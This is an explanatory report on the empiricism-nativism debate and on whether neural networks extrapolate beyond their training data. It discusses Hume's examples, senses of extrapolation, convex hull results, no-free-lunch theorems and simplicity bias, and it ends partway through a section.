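# How far concepts learned from experience extend beyond the training data

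## What is the dispute about learning from experience?

Empiricists and nativists disagree about where the mind's general concepts come from. Empiricists hold that people acquire them from experience by general-purpose learning, while nativists hold that learning depends on innate knowledge, or on innate machinery specific to domains such as number or other people's minds. The dispute goes back to Plato, who leaned towards innate knowledge, and Aristotle, who opposed him. It has revived with deep learning, the method of training many-layered artificial neural networks on large numbers of examples. Such networks start with little or no knowledge of their subject and can learn to recognise chairs, play Go and write prose. People disagree about whether the networks form concepts that hold in new kinds of cases or only interpolate between their training examples.

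### Three cases from Hume

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave a classic statement of empiricism in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748; 1910 edition). He divided the contents of the mind into impressions, which a person has while seeing, feeling or wanting something, and ideas, which he held to be fainter copies of impressions that remain for use in thinking. Three of his examples show how far he thought experience could take someone.

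Hume held that imagination, however inventive it seems, can only combine, rearrange, enlarge and shrink what the senses have supplied. One of his examples is a golden mountain, which nobody has seen but anyone familiar with gold and with mountains can imagine by joining the two. *Of the Origin of our Ideas*, the opening section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, gives another example, a New Jerusalem with golden pavements and ruby walls.

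Hume admitted an exception to his rule that simple ideas are copied from experience. He imagined a man who has seen colours of every kind for thirty years, except one shade of blue. If all the other blues are laid out before him from deepest to lightest, he will notice a wider step where the shade is missing. Hume expected most people to agree that the man could then imagine the missing shade without ever having seen it. This breaks the rule because Hume counted each shade as a simple idea, one without parts, so the man can't form it by combining other ideas. Hume argued that neighbouring shades must be distinct ideas, because otherwise one could pass by tiny steps to the most remote colour and would have to call that the same idea too. He set the example aside as too singular to change a general maxim.

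Hume thought that nobody could form an accurate idea of the taste of a pineapple without having tasted one, even by combining familiar tastes in the imagination. He made the same point about colours for a person born blind, and he allowed that other beings may have senses that humans cannot conceive of.

A present-day reader may find it odd that the missing shade of blue bothered Hume more than the golden mountain did. The shade looks easy for a learner that fits a smooth curve through its examples, because the neighbouring shades on both sides nearly determine the answer. To form the idea of the mountain, the learner must be able to detach parts from the settings in which it met them and recombine them. The taste of pineapple seems out of reach unless the learner already has something of the right sort. Another awkward case in the *Enquiry* is the idea of God, which Hume derived from the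 goodness and wisdom that people find in their own minds, augmented "without limit". This extends a quality beyond every degree of it that anyone has observed, and Hume treated the step as routine.

### Empiricism and nativism as positions of degree

Popular versions of the dispute ask whether the mind starts as a blank slate. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of deep learning, has put the blank-slate view into a formula, which Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, quotes in order to reject it as a picture of empiricism:

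cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for algorithms, *r* for formats of representation, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. In Marcus's account, an empiricist sets *k* and *r* to zero, sets *a* close to zero and attributes the rest to *e*.

Hardly anyone believes that the mind starts out completely blank. The philosopher Cameron Buckner points out in *Empiricism without Magic* that a mind with no resources for perception, memory, attention or association would learn nothing from any amount of experience. Even the behaviourists, who tried to explain behaviour by simple conditioning, assumed innate drives, reflexes and biases of attention.

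Empiricists and nativists disagree about which psychological structures are unlearned. Margolis and Laurence (2024), in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate*, use the term "acquisition base" for all the unlearned structures that everything else rests on. An empiricist base contains mostly sensory and motor representations, along with domain-general learning mechanisms, which work on any subject. A nativist base (they write "rationalist") also includes abstract representations and domain-specific mechanisms, which serve only one domain. Buckner contrasts a domain-specific prey detector, which responds only to flies and controls only the darting of a tongue, with a domain-general memory store, which can record any experience.

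In *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Cain describes two extreme views and finds problems with both, though many views are possible between them. Radical empiricism holds that general learning mechanisms build every concept out of perceptual materials. Infants would then have to learn, slowly and at some risk, things that have been true and vital throughout human evolution. The view also has trouble with concepts like cause, which the senses don't supply. Massive modularity holds that evolution equipped the mind with many task-specific modules, such as one for detecting cheats. It rests on rather speculative evidence about ancestral life, and it is hard to reconcile with the fact that people have learned to live everywhere from the tropics to the Arctic.

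Core knowledge, which belongs in the middle, is the early-developing human understanding of objects, agents, number and space that some psychologists think is innate. Elizabeth Spelke, the best-known advocate of this view, counts six systems, for objects, places, numbers, forms, agents and social beings.

Margolis and Laurence think that six systems are too few. In *The Building Blocks of Thought* (2024), they argue that many concepts in many domains are either innate or produced by special-purpose learning mechanisms. Jerry Fodor went further and treated even CARBURETOR as innate, though Buckner charitably reads him as meaning only that the mind starts with blank placeholders that the right experience can trigger.

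### How a network learns

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums and passes the output to the next layer. The last layer gives an answer, such as a probability for each possible label.

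The weights usually start out random. Training then runs through examples, each pairing an input with the right answer. For a language model the input is a stretch of text and the right answer is whatever came next. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's answer was from the right one. For every weight *w* the training program works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss *L*, and by how much, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

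new *w* = old *w* − η × (slope of *L* with respect to *w*)

The number η sets the step size. After many steps, the loss is low. No programmer writes down what a chair is. If the network has anything like a concept of a chair, it is in the weights.

A large enough network can memorise its training examples, so a low loss on them proves little. Researchers therefore keep back a test set, which is a set of examples not used to adjust the weights. The meaning of the test score depends on where those examples come from. The training distribution is the source of the training examples, including the probability of drawing each one. If a researcher shuffles a set of daylight photographs of furniture, trains on nine tenths of them and tests on the rest, the test photographs are in-distribution because they are new pictures from the same source. Photographs taken at night, or line drawings of the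 same furniture, are out-of-distribution (OOD) because they come from a different source.

An OOD case can be close to the training data. If a network trains on every shade of blue but one, the missing shade is strictly OOD because the source never supplies it, yet it lies between shades that the source does supply. Predicting for such in-between cases is interpolation, and predicting for cases outside the region or kinds already seen is extrapolation, though both words have more than one sense.

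The remaining idea is inductive bias, and a small example shows why every learner needs one. Suppose the inputs 1, 2, 4 and 5 come with the answers 1, 2, 4 and 5. The rule "the answer equals the input" fits perfectly. So does this one:

answer = *x* + (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 4)(*x* − 5)

The added product is zero at each of the four examples, so the loss is zero for both rules and the data favour neither. For the input 3, in the gap, the plain rule gives 3 and the complicated rule gives 7. For the input 6, just past the end, they give 6 and 46. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit its data equally well. Examples are a preference for simple formulas, the way the network's layers connect, and the details of the training procedure. A related term, prior, covers any knowledge or bias that a learner has before it meets the task, wherever it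 came from.

### Buckner's moderate empiricism

Buckner defends "origin empiricism", a version of empiricism that openly accepts inductive biases and concerns only where ideas originate. It rules out innate ideas about particular domains but allows innate faculties that work on any material, such as memory, imagination, attention and reflection. Buckner argues that Locke and Hume always took these faculties for granted. When Locke called the mind blank, he meant that it starts without ideas. Fodor and his co-author Zenon Pylyshyn accused Hume of cheating by assuming a faculty of imagination. Buckner replies in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* that Hume's principle covers the first appearance of simple ideas and does not require anyone to learn how to imagine.

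Buckner amends the principle so that the mind's simple concepts arise from "systematic, domain-general transformations of sensory impressions" rather than as copies. The change addresses an old difficulty about abstraction, the forming of a general concept or rule from particular cases. Locke said that the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once", and Berkeley mocked him for it. Berkeley and Hume preferred to let a particular triangle stand in for the rest. But the mind then needs a way to choose suitable stand-ins and ignore their accidental features, which Hume could explain only by a "magical faculty in the soul".

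*Empiricism without Magic* identifies a candidate mechanism in deep convolutional networks, the kind that made image recognition work in the 2010s. Layer by layer, such a network converts a picture into formats that depend less and less on what Buckner calls nuisance variation, such as position, size or pose. Photographs of quite different chairs can then end up with similar codes, without any contradictory picture of a chair-in-general. This is a good explanation of how abstraction from examples is possible, but it doesn't settle how far the resulting concept extends, since a network may become tolerant only of the kinds of variation in its training photographs.

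The two camps' most concrete argument over what counts as innate is also about convolution. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter to every part of an image, so a pattern learned in one corner is recognized in the others. In a public debate in 2017, Marcus told Yann LeCun, who pioneered the design, that this amounted to innate knowledge, and quoted LeCun's own 1989 description of it as "a priori knowledge of the task". Buckner replies that a bias is still empiricist if it can serve many other kinds of data, as this one can. He applies the same standard to AlphaZero, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, which its makers advertised as starting from a blank slate. Its procedure for searching through possible moves meets the standard because it would work in many domains, but he considers fitting the size of its layers to Go before training "more suspect".

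The standard is reasonable, but it doesn't draw a sharp line between nativism and empiricism. OBJECT and NUMBER apply to a very wide range of things, and Buckner concedes that one referee's "slightly nativist" may be another's "mostly empiricist". The contrast is clearer in practice, where nativists in AI want to write certain knowledge in by hand, as rules or symbols, while empiricists want general mechanisms that learn it. Buckner proposes building both kinds of system and comparing them.

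Such a comparison would be only limited evidence about how children learn. Networks have no bodies or childhoods, and Buckner himself describes them as very partial models of intelligence. A network's success would show that general-purpose learning can extract a given concept from a given body of data, which refutes the claim that this is impossible. Showing that people learn the concept the same way would require further evidence about brains. If a network failed, that would be evidence against its particular design and training data, but only weak evidence against empiricism.

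### Two rival claims

Critics of deep learning say that the concepts a network learns work only near or between its training examples, because the network lacks the built-in structure that lets a child make sense of a new situation. On this view, a network's good scores reflect the size of its training set more than any understanding of the subject.

The opposing claim is that concepts learned from enough experience extend further beyond the training data. The most radical version is a common reading of *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. On this reading, general intelligence will arrive once people stop programming human knowledge into machines and supply more data and computation. Buckner doubts that Sutton meant quite that, and Buckner's own version of the claim requires the right general-purpose biases as well as the data.

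Both claims about networks are separate from claims about human nature. Someone could think that people learn nearly all their concepts but that current networks learn poorly. Someone else could accept that networks generalize far beyond their training data and still think infants have core knowledge, because infants learn from far less data.

More experience can also give a network a better concept or make more of the world familiar, and these look alike in the network's behaviour. Adding night photographs to the training set will let a network recognise chairs at night, but that doesn't show it could have done so without them. Testing whether more experience produces concepts that extend further therefore requires cases that the added data doesn't cover, and researchers have to decide what counts as covered.

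## What counts as going beyond the training data?

Researchers who disagree about whether neural networks extrapolate often mean different things by "extrapolate". The word has at least four senses, and a clock can illustrate them all. Suppose someone records where the tip of an hour hand is at many moments between nine and twelve in the morning. Each record consists of two numbers, the tip's horizontal and vertical position relative to the clock's centre.

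### Four senses of extrapolation

In one sense, going beyond the training data means predicting outside its convex hull, the shape that the training points enclose. If you push a pin into the clock face at every recorded position of the tip and stretch a rubber band around the pins, the hull is the band and everything inside it. It contains every weighted average of the pins' positions, where the weights are never negative and add up to one. Predicting inside the hull is interpolation, and predicting outside it is extrapolation. This definition gives odd results for the clock. The pins lie on an arc, but the band runs straight from each pin to the next, so any unrecorded position of the tip falls slightly outside the band and counts as extrapolation, no matter how many positions are recorded. The point halfway along the straight line from the nine to the twelve counts as interpolation, though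 the tip never goes there.

In another sense, a case goes beyond the training data when it falls outside the support of the training distribution, the region where the source has any probability of producing a case. Here the support is the arc from nine to twelve. The position at 10:17 is inside it even if nobody recorded that minute, while the position at four o'clock is outside. Leaving the support is a stricter condition than being out-of-distribution, since two sources can cover the same region with different probabilities.

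But the four o'clock position is still on the circle. Each record has two numbers, but both depend only on the time, so the records lie on a one-dimensional curve. Mathematicians call such a curve, or a smooth surface of any dimension, a manifold. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural data such as photographs also lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw measurements. Extrapolating in this sense means leaving the surface, as the tip would if someone bent the hand.

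The last sense concerns the rules and factors that produced the data. An hour hand goes round once every twelve hours. This rule also holds at four o'clock, so a learner that had found it could predict a position it had never seen. If the clock ran backwards, the morning's records would not help the learner predict where the hand would be.

Whether a test case goes beyond the training data can also depend on how the data are written down, even when the rule to be learned stays the same. Marcus trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, recounts that it worked for nearby even numbers and gave nonsense for odd ones. On the number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8, so the network failed at interpolation. In binary, every even number ends in 0, so an odd number has a 1 where every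 training input had a 0, and it lies outside both the hull and the support.

### Why almost everything is outside the hull

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, adopted the hull definition and argued that above about 100 dimensions a new case almost never falls inside the hull of any realistic training set. Even a greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, is a point in 784 dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already used the same definition to argue that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when the test cases come from the same source as the training cases, because volume in high dimensions concentrates near the boundary. The inner 90% of a disc's radius encloses 81% of its area, but in a 100-dimensional ball it encloses only 0.9 to the power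 100, or about 0.003%, of the volume.

A short argument shows how many samples the hull needs. Scatter *N* points in a ball of radius 1 and pick any position *x* in their hull. Since *x* is a weighted average of the points, at least one of them, *p*, reaches as far as *x* or further in the direction of *x*. It follows that *x* lies in the smaller ball whose diameter is the line from the centre to *p*. That ball has at most half the radius of the big one, so in *d* dimensions it has at most 1/2^*d* of the volume. The *N* small balls together cover the hull, which gives

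share of the ball inside the hull ≤ *N* / 2^*d*

For a new point to have an even chance of landing inside, *N* must therefore be at least 2^(*d* − 1), which doubles with each extra dimension. This is 512 points in 10 dimensions, about 524,000 in 20, 537 million in 30 and 6 × 10^29 in 100.

Balestriero and colleagues give a theorem with a much lower threshold, which they credit to Bárány and Füredi (1988). It states that as *d* grows, the probability of landing in the hull tends to 0 if *N* is below 2^(*d*/2)/*d* and to 1 if *N* is above it. The second half can't be right for a new point. In 20 dimensions the threshold is about 51 points, whose hull covers less than 0.005% of the ball. Bárány and Füredi's result concerns whether any point of a sample falls inside the hull of the others, which happens with far fewer points because any one of them could do so. Balestriero and colleagues say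 elsewhere that the dataset must be of order 2^*d*, and the correction strengthens their case.

Real images aren't spread evenly through a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues also tested three standard image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They took patches of increasing size from the centre of each image. The share of test patches inside the training hull fell exponentially with the number of pixels and was negligible long before the patches reached full size.

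A trained network might rearrange the images so that new ones fall inside the hull. To test this, the team ran the images through ResNet-18, a common image network already trained on ImageNet, which turns each picture into 512 numbers. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random and counted the test images inside the hull.

| Images | Training images | Inside hull, 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
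|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Adding numbers can only push points out of the hull, so with all 512 the share must be close to zero.

They concluded that current networks extrapolate, and that extrapolation therefore doesn't indicate poor performance. But nearly all test images lie outside the hull, including those that networks classify easily, so the hull can't distinguish easy cases from hard ones. They accept this and call for better geometrical definitions. Their result counts against using the hull to define extrapolation, but doesn't show that networks reach far beyond their data. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also reports that test images lie outside the hull to an extent that is "significant yet limited".

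### Interpolation on a learned surface

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, thinks interpolation should be judged on the surface where the data lie. In the textbook *Deep Learning with Python* (third edition, 2025, with Matthew Watson), he compares that surface to a sheet of paper crumpled into a ball, which training gradually uncrumples. Once the sheet is flat, the network can handle a new case by moving smoothly between neighbouring examples, even if the straight line between them in the original space leaves the sheet. Chollet thinks this explains intuition and pattern recognition. He attributes people's ability to cope with wholly unfamiliar situations, which the textbook calls "extreme generalization", to other mechanisms, including abstraction, reasoning and innate priors.

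The hull result doesn't refute Chollet, even though it holds for data that vary along a single curve. In Balestriero and colleagues' tests on such artificial data, the number of samples needed for the hull to contain new points grew exponentially with the number of dimensions in the smallest flat space containing the curve. In the clock example, every new position on the arc is outside the hull, but a learner that works with the time of day finds it between two familiar times.

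Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, tested this on small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. He trained a second network to compress the activity of the last 128 units before the output into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough for the original network to classify as accurately from the reconstructed activity as from the original activity. In this compressed space, nearly all the test images lay inside the training hull. With 16 numbers about half did, so he could compare images inside and outside. Whether an image was inside the hull was an unreliable guide to whether the network classified it correctly, and its closeness to a training image was a much better one.

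Compression can create this result artificially. Balestriero and colleagues showed that compressing the corners of a high-dimensional cube into two dimensions makes them appear to lie among one another, though each is outside the hull of the rest. Bonnasse-Gahot partly addressed this concern by checking accuracy, which showed that the compressed version keeps what the classifier needs. His finding about distance is more important and doesn't depend on the hull, but it comes from small networks and from test images with the same source as the training images.

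One problem with Chollet's view is that researchers may count any success as interpolation if they can find the surface only by looking inside the network. The claim is informative only if they can identify before the test which cases are on the surface. Freeborn thinks that both accounts are probably right, and that most predictions lie outside the hull but near the surface. He suspects that networks extrapolate poorly once they leave the surface.

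Outside the support, a learner's success depends on its assumptions. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, consider data on drugs that patients take one at a time. On a graph with one drug's dose on each axis, all the training cases lie along the axes and every combination lies in the empty space between them. They prove that the single-drug data determine the effects of combinations, within the doses already tried, if the effects have a certain mathematical form. One condition is that random variation enters before the formula's non-linear step, not after it. *Into the danger zone* (2026) gives conditions for stable prediction outside the sampled region, also for restricted classes of functions. Both papers prove what is possible when their assumptions hold, which doesn't imply that an ordinary network will achieve it.

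### Do brains succeed by interpolation?

The neuroscientists Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue in *Direct-fit to nature* that brains succeed by interpolation, and that psychologists have underrated it because laboratory experiments sample the world narrowly. If they are right, networks that mostly interpolate do not necessarily learn in a different or inferior way from people.

In one experiment illustrating interpolation, a network of about 180,000 weights was trained on 10,000 noisy points from a sine wave between −5 and 5. It matched the wave almost perfectly at new points within that range but failed outside it. A second network, which predicted how a wave would continue, was trained on frequencies from 2.5 to 4.5 cycles per second, excluding exactly 3 and 4. It could handle 3 and 4 but not 1, 2, 5 or 6.

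Someone who knew the sine rule would have done better on these tests, but the authors point out that this holds only if the rule continues outside the data. They replaced the wave with an arbitrary wiggle that had no simple formula and trained the first network on 30,000 points from the whole range. The network fitted it well, while the sine rule would have been useless. They think the natural world often resembles the wiggle, and that a learner with enough varied experience seldom needs to extrapolate because it meets little outside that experience. They call this way of learning "direct fit" and compare it to natural selection, which produces working wings without any knowledge of aerodynamics.

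Hasson and colleagues' main example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network that trained on 200 million pictures of 8 million people and can recognise people who weren't among them. They say that if it had trained without East Asian faces, it would have been worse at recognising them, as people often are with faces from groups they seldom meet. They also note that people are good at recognising the roughly 5,000 faces they know and much worse with strangers. They predict that FaceNet would behave more like a person if it trained on 5,000 people, but they didn't test this.

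The argument is persuasive about faces, but "dense" sampling is hard to take literally. Hasson and colleagues put the number of dimensions along which faces vary at 100 or more. Even two values for each of 100 dimensions give about 10^30 combinations, and 200 million pictures could cover every combination for only 27 dimensions. Either faces vary along far fewer than 100 dimensions, or the network generalizes from sparse data by treating some dimensions separately and recombining them, which is a more powerful ability than filling gaps between neighbours.

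The limited amount of human experience is another problem. Hasson and colleagues cite GPT-2, an early language model trained on 40 gigabytes of text, and studies in which children hear several million words a year. At about six bytes a word, GPT-2's text would take a child more than a thousand years to hear. Children also see, act and get responses from other people, which must help. Hasson and colleagues add that the genome may supply very strong priors, though they doubt that these include explicit knowledge of particular domains. But the more the priors contribute, the less of the brain's success comes from dense sampling.

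"Direct Fit to Nature" (2020) acknowledges that people can seek general rules and extrapolate to qualitatively new situations, and that this seemed out of reach for direct-fit models at the time. It leaves open how such abilities arise from direct fit. Its argument therefore makes it plausible that much of perception and everyday skill is interpolation, but doesn't settle whether abstraction is.

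### Extrapolation as a sign of understanding

Freeborn thinks arguments about extrapolation are often really about understanding. By his definition, a system understands some property of a thing if it contains a model that tracks real regularities in the thing, has a stable connection to it, and can be used to derive reliable predictions. Understanding comes in degrees. For example, Tycho Brahe had accurate records of where Mars had been and could predict its position by interpolating. Johannes Kepler could derive the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and Isaac Newton could derive the ellipse from a law of force.

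The example also shows that whether a forecast extrapolates depends on which variable is considered. Every forecast extrapolates in time, because future dates are outside the range of past ones. But Mars returns to the same parts of its orbit, so the forecast may be interpolation with respect to orbital position. Brahe's success with future dates therefore doesn't show that he understood the pattern well.

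Freeborn's own criterion starts from compression. Write *L*(*D*) for the length of the shortest plain listing of the data, *L*(*H*) for the length of a hypothesis, and *L*(*D* | *H*) for the length of whatever the hypothesis leaves unexplained. The hypothesis has found some structure if

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*) < *L*(*D*)

Kepler's ellipse easily passes the test of compressing its data, unlike a lookup table. But compression isn't enough to show that a concept extends beyond the training data, because a network can also compress its training pictures by relying on an accidental regularity, such as the background behind an animal. Changing the background while keeping the animal the same would expose this shortcut. Extrapolation is most informative when the test breaks an accidental pattern and leaves the real one intact.

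Success outside the convex hull of the training data is almost no evidence of understanding, because ordinary test images also fall outside it. Success outside the support of the training distribution is better evidence, provided it holds across varied cases. The variety matters because a learner biased towards straight lines will extrapolate a straight line correctly without having learned anything deep about it.

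Failure is harder to interpret. Freeborn counts an athlete who reliably catches a ball as understanding something about its flight, though the athlete would presumably misjudge a throw on the Moon. He concludes that networks often have understanding, but in locally reliable fragments that seldom join into general principles. On this view, a failed test shows a limit of the network's understanding rather than its absence.

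### Which sense the later tests use

The tests in the rest of the report differ in how much of the process that produced the training data still holds, and none of them depends on the hull.

| Kind of test | What is new | Sense of extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Curves and physical systems beyond the measured range | Larger or smaller values under the same rule | Outside the support |
| Familiar words, shapes or commands in new arrangements | The combination | Outside the support, with familiar factors and rules |
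| Pictures in unfamiliar styles or conditions | The appearance of familiar things | Off the surface of the training pictures, or far from them on it |
| Familiar problems for language models with changed wording or numbers | The surface details | Outside the support, if the training text contains no close relative |
| ARC, Chollet's set of grid puzzles, each with its own rule | The rule | Outside the rules behind the earlier examples |

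## Can a learner generalize without built-in assumptions?

A learner that goes beyond its data has to choose among many continuations that fit the data equally well. Hume argued that neither logic nor experience can justify the choice, and computer scientists have since proved related results about learning machines. People often cite these results to argue that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed bias, as Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, but the theorems support a weaker conclusion.

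### Hume's sunrise and Goodman's emeralds

The sun has risen every morning so far, and nearly everyone expects it to rise tomorrow. Hume asked what justifies this expectation. Logic doesn't, because a morning without a sunrise involves no contradiction. The past success of such predictions doesn't either, because it supports future predictions only if the future will resemble the past, which is the assumption that needs justifying. Hume thought people make these predictions out of custom, without a justification, and he didn't want them to stop.

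The philosopher Nelson Goodman added another difficulty in the 1950s. Even if the future resembles the past, a learner still has to know in which respect. In Goodman's example, a thing is "grue" if someone examines it before the year 2100 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so every one is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for emeralds first examined from 2100 on.

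Goodman argued that "grue" cannot be dismissed just because its definition contains a date, since which words need a date in their definitions depends on the vocabulary one starts with. Let "bleen" describe things that are blue if examined before 2100 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if examined before 2100, and otherwise bleen", so for them "green" would be the word with a date in its definition. Goodman's solution was to favour words that people have already used in many successful predictions, so the preference for "green" rests on a history of use.

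### Why every learner needs a bias

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell brought the problem into machine learning in 1980. He argued that a learner needs an inductive bias, meaning some basis for choosing between rules "other than strict consistency with the instances" (quoted in Gordon and desJardins). A learner with no bias would treat all the rules that fit its examples alike. For any new case, half of those rules would give one answer and half the other, so the learner could only guess.

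Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use bowls of oatmeal to illustrate this. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so three bits describe it and there are 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty (T) or not (N), which allows 2⁸ = 256 possible labellings. Suppose a learner tastes six kinds and likes none of them. That rules out 252 labellings and leaves four, one for each way of labelling the two remaining kinds. The table gives the share of those two kinds that the learner gets wrong.

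| Learner's guess | If the truth is NN | If NT | If TN | If TT | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| NT | 50% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| TN | 50% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| TT | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Guessing NN continues the pattern and guessing TT goes against it, but each is wrong half the time on average. This holds whatever labels the first six kinds have, so it holds across all 256 labellings.

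Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version, now the best-known of the "no-free-lunch" theorems. For any two learning algorithms, there are as many possible target rules for which the first makes fewer errors on unseen cases as there are for which the second does. With two labels, this means that

average error on unseen cases, over all possible labellings = 1/2

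for every algorithm. The theorem doesn't apply to every way of measuring error, but it applies to the share of wrong answers. It covers cross-validation, in which a researcher holds back parts of the training data and picks the method that predicts them best. It also covers what Wolpert calls "anti-cross-validation", which means picking the method that predicts them worst.

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) shows that a learner's performance depends on the inner product of two vectors, each with an entry for every possible target rule. Roughly speaking, one vector holds the weight the learner gives each rule, and the other holds the probability that the rule is true. The learner performs well when it gives more weight to the more probable rules. If every rule is equally probable, every choice of weights performs equally well.

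### Is the average over all labellings relevant?

Giving every labelling the same probability is a very strong assumption, even though it looks neutral. It makes the taste of each untried bowl a coin toss, independent of how the other bowls tasted. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree with earlier critics that this amounts to assuming a world in which learning is impossible. They cite the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who noted that someone who gives equal probability to all endless sequences of yes and no is certain in advance that no computer program could generate the true sequence.

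Wolpert argued that anyone who prefers one algorithm must justify the preference, because different probability distributions over learning problems favour different algorithms, and the uniform distribution is the average of them all. He did not claim that algorithms perform equally well in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that averaging this way assumes uniformity again, because it gives equal weight to every distribution. They think Wolpert must justify both the uniform distribution and the idea that learning problems come from a probability distribution at all.

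They accept a weaker result that doesn't depend on that distribution. For every algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. For example, if the truth is TT, the learner that guesses NN is entirely wrong and the one that guesses TT is entirely right. Every such algorithm therefore has a bias that suits it to some situations and not to others.

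Sterkenburg and Grünwald deny that this undermines the standard methods of machine learning, because many of those methods require the user to state the bias openly. In empirical risk minimization, the user supplies a set *F* of candidate rules, and the algorithm picks the one that makes the fewest errors on *n* training examples. If *F* is finite and the examples come independently from one source, then

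expected error of the chosen rule − error of the best rule in *F* ≤ √(ln |*F*| / 2*n*)

where |*F*| is the number of candidates. With a million candidates and 10,000 examples, the right-hand side is about 0.026, so the chosen rule is expected to be at most 2.6 percentage points worse than the best one available. An algorithm that picked the candidate with the most training errors would end up close to the worst rule in *F*. Relative to a given *F*, then, the sensible method has a justification that the perverse one lacks.

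This guarantee covers only new cases from the same source, not out-of-distribution cases. It also doesn't justify the choice of *F*, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that asking for such a justification leads back to Hume's original problem. A neural network's bias isn't written down as a list of candidate rules, and they add that deep learning fits their account less neatly because it is hard to separate the method from the model.

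### Simplicity as a general-purpose bias

Goldblum and colleagues think that one broad bias, a preference for simplicity, suits most real data. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs the data. A very short program can print a million alternating 0s and 1s, but the shortest program that prints the results of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the list of results. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so at most about one in 524,000 strings of a given length has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself.

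Nearly all the labellings of a large dataset are patternless in this way, and Wolpert's average gives them nearly all the weight. To show that real labellings are different, Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress them, much as Kepler's ellipse compresses a table of planetary positions. For two standard image collections and most of the data tables they tried, the network plus a list of corrections was much shorter than the list of labels.

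They also looked for a simplicity bias in the networks. In one experiment, they took tables on subjects such as airline delays and ad clicks, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and trained convolutional networks on the images. Convolution is designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are related, but neighbouring columns in a table have no such relationship. The networks still predicted well, and a mathematical bound based only on the simplicity of what they had learned accounted for most of their accuracy.

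Another experiment measured the probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to number sequences generated by arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which comes from (2 + *i*) × *i*. The probability fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for the sequence. GPT-3 might have learned this preference from the human writing it trained on, so the researchers also generated sequences of ten symbols from copies of an older model, GPT-2, with random weights. Even these untrained copies were exponentially more likely to produce repetitive sequences than irregular ones, and training strengthened the tendency.

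The result for random weights matters to the dispute between empiricists and nativists because such a network has no knowledge of any subject but still has a useful bias. The bias is modest, since a tendency to repeat symbols is far from a tendency to find the shortest law behind a set of measurements. Goldblum and colleagues also acknowledge that a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, does a limited amount of computation on each input. Many short programs that would generalize well therefore take too many steps for it to run.

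Goodman's difficulty also affects simplicity, because program length depends on the programming language. In a language with "grue" as a basic term, the grue rule would be the shorter one. Changing the language changes the complexity of any data by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. That hardly matters for a large dataset, but it can change which of two short rules is shorter.

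Experience gives some reason to expect simple rules, at least in physics. Rowan (2026), in *From Inverse Problems to Neural Operators*, takes it as an empirical fact that the equations of physical systems are simple and have few terms, while allowing that scientists may favour simple equations partly for convenience. But expecting future equations to be simple because past ones were is itself an induction, so it can't solve Hume's problem of justifying induction.

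### Rules that agree inside the data and diverge outside

Even a learner that prefers simple rules can find several that fit its data. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) compares *y* = *x*² with an exponential curve equivalent to *y* = 4^(*x* − 1). Both have short formulas and smooth curves. They are equal at *x* = 1 and *x* = 2, and at *x* = 1.5 they give 2.25 and 2. At *x* = 10 they give 100 and 262,144.

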